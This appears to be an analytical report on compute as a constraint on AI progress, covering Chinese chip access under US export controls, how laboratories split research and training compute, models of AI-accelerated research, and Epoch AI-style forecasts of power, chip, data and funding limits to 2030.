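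Part of the explanation may be that xAI used its compute inefficiently or that DeepSeek's methods are better than average. Distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models, may also have contributed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained that Chinese startups do this, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The Chinese model benefits from compute that an American company paid for. Distillation can help a developer catch up cheaply, but it is less useful for overtaking the model being copied.

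Benchmark scores may also make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is. A developer can tune a model for well-known tests, and training on answers copied from another model helps most with the kinds of question that people often ask. The scores also don't measure how many people a developer can serve. A country with few chips could build a strong model and still be unable to run it for most of the users who want it.

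### Chips from outside the experiment

Some leading Chinese models may have been trained on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow NVIDIA to export to China, rather than on less advanced hardware. The research group Unemployment Labs examined traces of the random numbers from which training starts. These numbers depend on how many processing units the chip has, so the group could look for the hardware that reproduces them. It linked six models from four companies to Blackwell chips, including V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The method was right for all 24 models tested whose hardware was known, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

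The evidence that developers started these models on Blackwell chips is fairly strong. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that the group used a real Blackwell chip to reproduce 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from the smaller V4 model. But a developer could start a model on one chip and train it on another, and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The traces can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Traces in the newest models tested from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others still pointed to Hopper chips.

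Chinese developers could plausibly have made up for the shortage by renting chips abroad or using smuggled ones. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. On smuggling, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. At the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs assumes, $3 billion would buy about 43,000 chips.

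Stockpiles delayed the effect of the memory controls. In December 2024, just before the controls took effect, Chinese customers bought enough HBM from Samsung for 875,000 Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks per chip.

### Do the controls bind, or do they spur efficiency?

The best evidence that the controls restrict Chinese companies is how much trouble those companies take to get around them. They would have little reason to rent Blackwell chips abroad if better software or domestic chips were good enough. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost NVIDIA $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200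 Chips to China* (2026). That forecast suggests a large demand for rented chips. NVIDIA expects to sell the chips to other customers.

IFP, an American think tank, estimates that unrestricted H200 exports to China would shrink the projected American advantage in AI compute to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold. The estimate depends on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 and other Hopper chips can't speed up.

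*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calls restrictions on hardware futile and presents evidence that Tencent and other Chinese companies use restricted chips. This is good evidence that the controls leak, but leaky controls can still make computing slower, scarcer and more expensive.

Scarcity explains some of Chinese developers' gains in efficiency. DeepSeek designed V3's communication around the H800's slow links between chips, and it would have had less reason to do so with ordinary H100s. But mixtures of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and smaller caches save any developer money, and companies with plenty of chips use them too. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them on larger clusters.

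The November rule could provide a cleaner test. If BIS can enforce it, developers that relied on rented Blackwell chips should fall further behind in 2027. If they keep up using domestic chips and the H200s they already own, better methods can replace more compute than the evidence so far has shown.

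## Does a shortage of compute hold back AI research itself?

Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, but developers need chips to find those methods. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly ten times as much on research and development compute as on the final training runs of its released models. A shortage of compute could therefore slow progress in two ways, by making models smaller and by giving researchers fewer chances to improve them. This second effect will matter even more if AI systems learn to do the researchers' work, because the supply of research labour could then grow much faster than the supply of chips.

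### Why finding better algorithms uses compute

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model's design or training will help, so they usually train two models that differ only in that change and compare their losses. They then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If a laboratory tests 200 ideas with two runs each, and each run uses 1% of the compute of the final training run, the tests use four times as much compute as the final run.

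López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Choosing the design and settings took 71% of the compute, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Safety analyses and tests for the published paper took another 11%, which left less than 4% for training the final models. Large experiments made up 13% of the runs but used nearly 89% of the compute.

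Unfamiliar designs need more exploration. Moshi, a speech model, builds on a fairly standard language model. Developing the language model took 6.5 times as much compute as its final run, while developing the speech model took about 40 times as much as its own final run.

Each added training stage also has its own settings to test. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Development's share was 68.5% for pretraining and over 91% for the post-training stages. In the group's earlier study, which focused on pretraining, development took about half of the total.

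### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI based its OpenAI estimate on press reports about documents the company showed to investors. The reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI doubled it to $2 billion and added the training compute, for a total of $5 billion on research and development. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, of which GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. For that run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $170 million and $790 million, so the 10% share for final runs is rough.

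The same reports probably explain why Whitfill and Wu put OpenAI's research compute at only a third of its training compute. The $3 billion for training must include many runs that never led to products, since the final runs of released models cost only about $500 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese companies from their stock-market filings:

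| Developer | Period or model | Share of final runs | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | Dollars |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | Dollars |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | Dollars |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 17.8% | Chip-hours |
| Kyutai | Moshi, without its language model | under 4% | Chip-hours |

A company behind the frontier could skip many experiments by copying methods the leaders have already tested. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

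Final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If experiments reach half the utilisation of final runs, then final runs that receive 10% of the spending perform 18% of the FLOP.

Research also competes with customers for chips. Research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). During 2025, OpenAI's total capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million. If the same shares apply to capacity at the end of each year, its research compute still tripled. The number of experiments can thus grow rapidly even during a chip shortage, which fits Demis Hassabis's remark that scarce chips held back Google's research only "a little bit".

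### What if AI supplied the researchers?

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as much research labour but no more compute for experiments. The speedup in its research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and on the weight of each input in the CES formula.

For a laboratory that minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its current share of spending. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Compute therefore made up 75% and 72% of the combined amounts. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs apart from inference, which puts the share of compute at 59% or more. Not all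 staff do research, so these shares may be too low. The table compares equal weights with a weight of 70% for compute:

| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour, equal weights | Limit with unlimited labour | Speed with 100 times the labour, compute at 70% | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 10 | None | 4.0 | None |
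| 2 | 30 | None | 14 | None |

All speeds are multiples of the present one. They may not last, because new ideas tend to get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu include this by writing the rate at which algorithms improve as

θ · A^φ · F^λ

Here θ is a constant, A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is research effort, the CES combination of compute and labour. Each advance makes the next proportional advance easier if φ is above one and harder if φ is below one. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows along with A.

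In this model, the condition for explosive progress on fixed hardware depends on σ. If σ is above one, the condition is φ + λ > 1. If σ is exactly one and compute has weight γ, labour's contribution is scaled by 1−γ, so the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. With φ at 0.3, λ at 0.9 and γ at 0.7, the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 0.57, so only the first condition is met. If σ is below one, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so φ must exceed one. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have started an explosion.

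### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Over the decade, compute did get much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

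In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research runs about as large as the company's biggest training runs. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which is a sign that the inputs are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for fixed proportions.

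Taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were right. That is some evidence for the second version, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which would make compute and labour mild complements. The data are too weak to show whether σ is above or below one.

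### The case that compute is a weak brake

Epoch AI argued that a software-driven acceleration would soon run short of compute. It cited a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that if this value held for AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, research could never go more than about six times faster than today, however many AI researchers were added. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

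Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an AI workforce could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI workers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. With so much labour available, a laboratory could also change how it does research, for example by designing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early.

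Davidson also argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these don't need less compute as algorithms improve, because the frontier moves too. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for a decade. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against fixed proportions, but laboratories also hired many more researchers over that decade, which could have hidden some of the effect of running fewer such experiments.

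After discussing with researchers what unlimited labour could do, Davidson finds a speed limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. That range depends on his giving compute and labour equal weights. If compute has a weight of 70%, a σ of 0.83 gives a limit of about 6, and σ would have to be about 0.9 for a thirtyfold speedup.

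He still gives only a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the compute bottleneck, AI systems will raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

A test by METR suggests that today's AI agents may run out of ideas before they run out of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe how agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars on inference and experiments. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents may get further.

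### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues present evidence against the assumption, made in the debate so far, that researchers can discover and use better algorithms with any amount of compute. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given pretraining result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the gain, they removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed.

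All the tested improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates added for mixtures of experts and for better data and tokenization (how text is split into tokens), the total factor was less than 100.

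Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch to early transformers alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better split between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same period could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

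The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation. It would shrink if someone found better settings for large LSTMs, which researchers have hardly studied. The total is also still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. But transformers also gained more from scale than LSTMs did in earlier experiments on speech recognition.

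Counting compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress is misleading, because an algorithm's advantage can depend on how much compute is used. The transformer dates from 2017, but its measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing as developers used more compute, even without any new discovery. Gundlach's group illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models trained on growing compute budgets. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms will keep improving at their past rate on fixed hardware may be counting gains that came from the hardware.

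The scale of experiments also affects which ideas researchers can find. An algorithm that helps only in large runs may look ordinary, or even harmful, in small ones. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that abundant AI researchers could rely on small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. They also point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, as some university groups already do. Past progress at small scale may therefore understate what a determined effort could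 achieve.

### When would progress sustain itself?

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if this loop alone makes capabilities grow ever faster, without more human researchers or compute. The condition is that the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

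The return to research is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort. The group sets it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. It uses 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle factor, the response of research effort to capability, then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

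The group has almost no direct evidence on that middle factor. Its rough estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This is below the threshold, but other plausible assumptions change both numbers:

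| Assumption | Threshold per point | Estimate per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year | 23% | 9% |
| The real gain in productivity is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a weight of 30% | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

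The tenfold rate is a published estimate for all algorithmic progress, including post-training, and the 2.1-fold rate is the estimate from Gundlach's group for pretraining. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the group thinks the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds this use worthwhile, though it takes chips that could otherwise run experiments.

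The calculation leaves out the money that more capable models bring in, which pays for more compute and makes acceleration easier to sustain. It also applies only to the present mix of labour and compute. Suppose labour starts with a weight of 30%, and AI then increases the supply of labour tenfold while hardware stays fixed. Another 1% of labour would still add 0.3% to research effort if σ is 1, but only 0.04% if σ is 0.5. In the second case, an acceleration that had passed the threshold could soon fall below it again.

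## Which constraint is expected to bind by 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI compared the inputs that could limit AI in 2030, such as power, memory chips and web data, by estimating the largest training run, in FLOP, that each would allow. It asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 to 2 × 10^29 in 2030. It concluded that runs of that size would probably be feasible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

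### From gigawatts and tokens to FLOP

Epoch AI based its power estimate on US data centres, which had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might hold a third of this and put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one training run spread over many sites. Epoch AI assumed that each H100 needs 1,700 watts and expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, 8 GW would then be enough for about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP in six months.

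Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For data, it added images and video to web text, counting each image or second of video as about 22 tokens, though anything from 2 to 290 seemed defensible. At 22 tokens, this roughly doubled the stock. For the latency limit, it used Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation but assumed larger batches and longer runs.

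| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 (80% range) | Largest run, FLOP (80% range) | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Data | 450–23,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 |

The last column is the geometric mean of each range's endpoints. For chips, it is close to the study's own median of 9 × 10^29.

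### Combining uncertain limits

A training run needs all four inputs, so the lowest limit sets the size of the largest feasible run. The median estimate of that size can be lower than the median estimate for any single limit.

Suppose power and chips each limit the largest training run to 1, 3 or 10 × 10^29 FLOP, with equal probability. Each limit has a median of 3 × 10^29. If the two are independent, at least one is 1 × 10^29 in five of the nine equally likely combinations, so the median feasible run is 1 × 10^29. Adding a third independent limit with the same distribution raises the chance of this lowest outcome from 56% to 70%. If the limits were always equal, the median would stay at 3 × 10^29.

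Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other. A longer training run also raises both the power limit and the chip limit.

If each of the study's four ranges is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the four are independent, the median feasible run is about 1 × 10^29 FLOP, and the chance that all four limits allow 2 × 10^29 is only about one in three. With perfect correlation, the chance rises to about one in two. The ranges alone therefore don't make 2 × 10^29 likely. Epoch AI's confidence makes more sense given its cautious assumptions. For example, it left out synthetic data and assumed that nobody would build more power supply than utilities and analysts already expected.

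### How the forecast has held up

Power capacity for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in the study. Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and by its later estimates the largest site had passed 1 GW in November 2026. It also estimated that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, as much as it had expected in the United States alone by 2030. Even if only half of that capacity was in the United States, the country had reached half the level forecast for 2030 within about a year and a half of the study.

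Chips have improved about as fast as the 44% a year that the study assumed, or faster. NVIDIA's Rubin, which came out about four years after the H100, is four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic (about 42% a year) and nearly nine times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic (72% a year). Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 1.8 million Rubin chips could do 2 × 10^29 FLOP in six months. According to its internal documents, Microsoft has about 2.2 million AI chips, most of them presumably much slower than Rubin.

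The study's biggest gap is memory. Epoch AI correctly named HBM and packaging as the two main limits on chip production, but it assumed that they would grow at similar rates, and HBM fell behind in 2025. Counting chips in H100-equivalents also hides the problem, because the unit measures only arithmetic. One Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but holds only 3.6 times as much memory. This memory shortfall matters more for serving models than for training them.

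Epoch AI also left out the slowdown that occurs when chips wait for data from memory, although it expected this to affect training before latency did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had calculated that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If utilisation then falls with the cube root of the number of chips, a run ten times that size needs about 32 times as many chips to finish in the same time, roughly three times as many as Epoch AI's study would predict. Later measurements of batch size suggest that the decline starts at a larger scale.

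The forecast itself is harder to check than its assumptions. Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 implies that the largest training run would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute, and there are no outside estimates, so nobody can say with confidence whether the trend has continued.

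A training run smaller than the trend predicts would not prove that developers had reached a physical limit. The news site Transformer gives two reasons for a pause in the growth of pretraining. Companies ran short of chips, since a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 200,000 of them, and researchers found ways to get more performance from the same compute. In the second case, developers could have trained a larger model but had better uses for the chips.

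### What changed in the 2025 forecast

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends existing trends instead of looking for the largest feasible training run. On those trends, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. The hardware would cost about $200 billion and draw around 10 GW.

That is more than the 6 GW that the 2024 study expected for twice as much compute. The earlier estimate was lower because Epoch AI had assumed that runs would become three times as long as the 72 days of Llama 3.1 405B. By 2025, the largest runs had reportedly settled at around two months, and a shorter run needs more power for the same amount of compute.

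Epoch AI changed its view of data more. It now thought that developers could exhaust public text before 2027, but that synthetic data and other media would let training continue to grow. For example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training turned tens of millions of tokens of human problems and answers into trillions of generated tokens. It remains uncertain how far such training improves skills that a program can't check, so these generated tokens support continued growth less strongly than the same amount of human text would.

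Epoch AI also noted that the world's stock of AI computing power was growing only 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. The largest runs can outgrow the stock for a while because a single run used only about 2.5% of it in 2025. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and runs don't get longer, that share nearly doubles each year. In early 2029 it would reach 26%, the share that the 2024 study expected one run to get. After that, the largest runs could grow only about as fast as the stock.

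### Capital and revenue

In its 2025 report, Epoch AI called investment a key uncertainty, because developers will build clusters of this size only if they expect the models to earn the money back. None of the physical inputs stood out as the likely limit.

The largest AI developers had billions of dollars in revenue in 2025, and it was growing two- to threefold a year. Whether that growth can pay for a $200 billion cluster by 2030 depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the hardware lasts five years, the cluster costs $40 billion a year before interest and electricity. A developer with $10 billion in revenue in 2025 that doubled it every year would have $320 billion in 2030, and the cluster would take an eighth of that. If revenue grew 50% a year instead, it would reach $76 billion, and the cluster would take more than half.

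Spending on chips has already exceeded what the stock market seemed to expect in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that year that NVIDIA's share price implied annual revenue of about $200 billion. NVIDIA's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to October 2026 alone. This is good evidence that buyers still had access to capital in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI pays for itself, because NVIDIA's revenue is a cost to AI companies, and some of them cover it with money from investors.

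Investors may also pay for value they expect much later. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so Epoch AI argues that investing trillions of dollars would make sense if AI could replace even a small part of that work. Investment could then keep growing faster than revenue for years, but it could also fall quickly if investors changed their minds.

### Why larger projects take longer

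Money also takes longer to turn into compute as projects grow. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI gives these rough estimates:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
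| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times slow growth only if they get longer. If every order takes two years and orders double each year, deliveries also double each year. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. In mid-2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 2.9 years. An extra year of lead time would raise that to 3.9 years, which is 1.8-fold growth a year.

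A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 at the original rate, or around 2032 if each tenfold increase added a year. Epoch AI gives 2035 because it expects investors to expand in stages and wait for the returns from each stage before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, since many companies have committed years ahead, as NVIDIA has with its memory contracts. Epoch AI also acknowledges that lead times might lengthen only half as much as it expects, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

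OpenAI's growth shows no such slowdown so far. Its computing capacity grew 4.4-fold during 2025. Even if a dollar bought 40% more computing power than a year earlier, capacity grew about threefold in dollar terms, well above 2.2-fold. But most of this capacity was ordered before the largest projects began, so the slowdown can't be tested until developers depend on new factories. If a laboratory gives its largest training runs a larger share of its compute, they could also keep growing quickly for a year or two after growth in its total compute slows.

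### A slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* gives the most specific forecast of when money will run short. The largest training systems had about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 and 100,000 H100s in 2024. The essay's forecast for 2026 was a system with at least 400,000 Blackwell chips, which would mean 160 times as much computing power as in 2022, or growth of 3.55-fold a year. The cost of the largest system would rise 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* describes $140 billion as just about plausible and $770 billion as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

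If spending stops growing, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The power of training systems would grow roughly 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter on the essay estimates growth from the supply side instead. If chip production rises by 30% a year and performance per chip by 20%, computing power grows 1.56-fold a year, so growth still slows, but by less than the essay estimates. Chip prices could also fall if demand weakens, because NVIDIA keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit. The essayist replied that removing all the avoidable margin would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years. A price cut helps only once, while the difference between 1.4-fold and 1.56-fold annual growth compounds.

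Text would also run short at this scale, though how short depends on the model's design. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which a 2028 system should manage according to the essay, needs about 400 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio. For a very sparse mixture of experts, the essay's figure is 1,400 trillion. Fourteen passes over 100 trillion tokens would reach that total, but by Muennighoff's formula they would be worth only about 970 trillion new tokens.

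A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that fast growth will end slightly later, with training systems reaching 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031. At that point, each leading company would spend at least $100 billion a year on training and inference together. After that, pretraining compute would grow little faster than chips get cheaper. The 2028 figure fits current construction plans, where the largest site is 2.3 GW.

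### What slower compute growth would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) · E^λ. This is Whitfill and Wu's formula with experimental compute (E) as the only research input and β measuring how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

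growth of the horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate, so if its compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year, horizons would double about every two years, compared with every seven months in the group's data.

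The group applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on that trend. The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

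Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family differ mainly in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little text. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. These results give only moderate support for a constant γ, because most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

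The model's strongest assumption is that experimental compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. This rules out an acceleration driven by AI systems doing the research. If human or AI researchers also contribute, continued growth in their number would reduce the slowdown, by an amount that depends on how far labour can replace compute.

The trend may also have changed, since METR has measured faster doubling for recent AI models. Within the model, faster growth in compute could explain this, but so could better training methods or AI help with research, which the model leaves out. Month-long tasks are also far longer than any METR has tested reliably. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data with new statistical models and examines when time horizons are a useful measure.

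AI progress might also not slow until some time after compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues assume that capability responds to compute immediately, but a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects laboratories to spend years learning to use the chips they already have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he would not expect progress to be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

### Why the rankings disagree

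The main forecasts name different limits, partly because they are about different things:

| Source | Expected limit | What it limits | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | Power, then chips | Largest feasible training run | 2030 |
| CSIS | Electricity | US computing capacity | From 2025 |
| SK hynix | Memory | World chip supply | Until 2030 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Investment | Largest run on current trends | 2030 |
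| Epoch AI on lead times | Construction and uncertain returns | One laboratory's total compute | To 2035 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Funding and text | Pretraining | After 2028 |

Forecasters who expect power or memory to be the limit assume there will be enough demand and look for what suppliers can't provide in time. Those who expect money to be the limit assume that suppliers can expand if somebody pays them. Both can be right at different times. In 2026 buyers had the money for more memory chips than the industry could make. By 2028 several new memory factories should be open, and their owners will need customers who can afford another large increase in spending.

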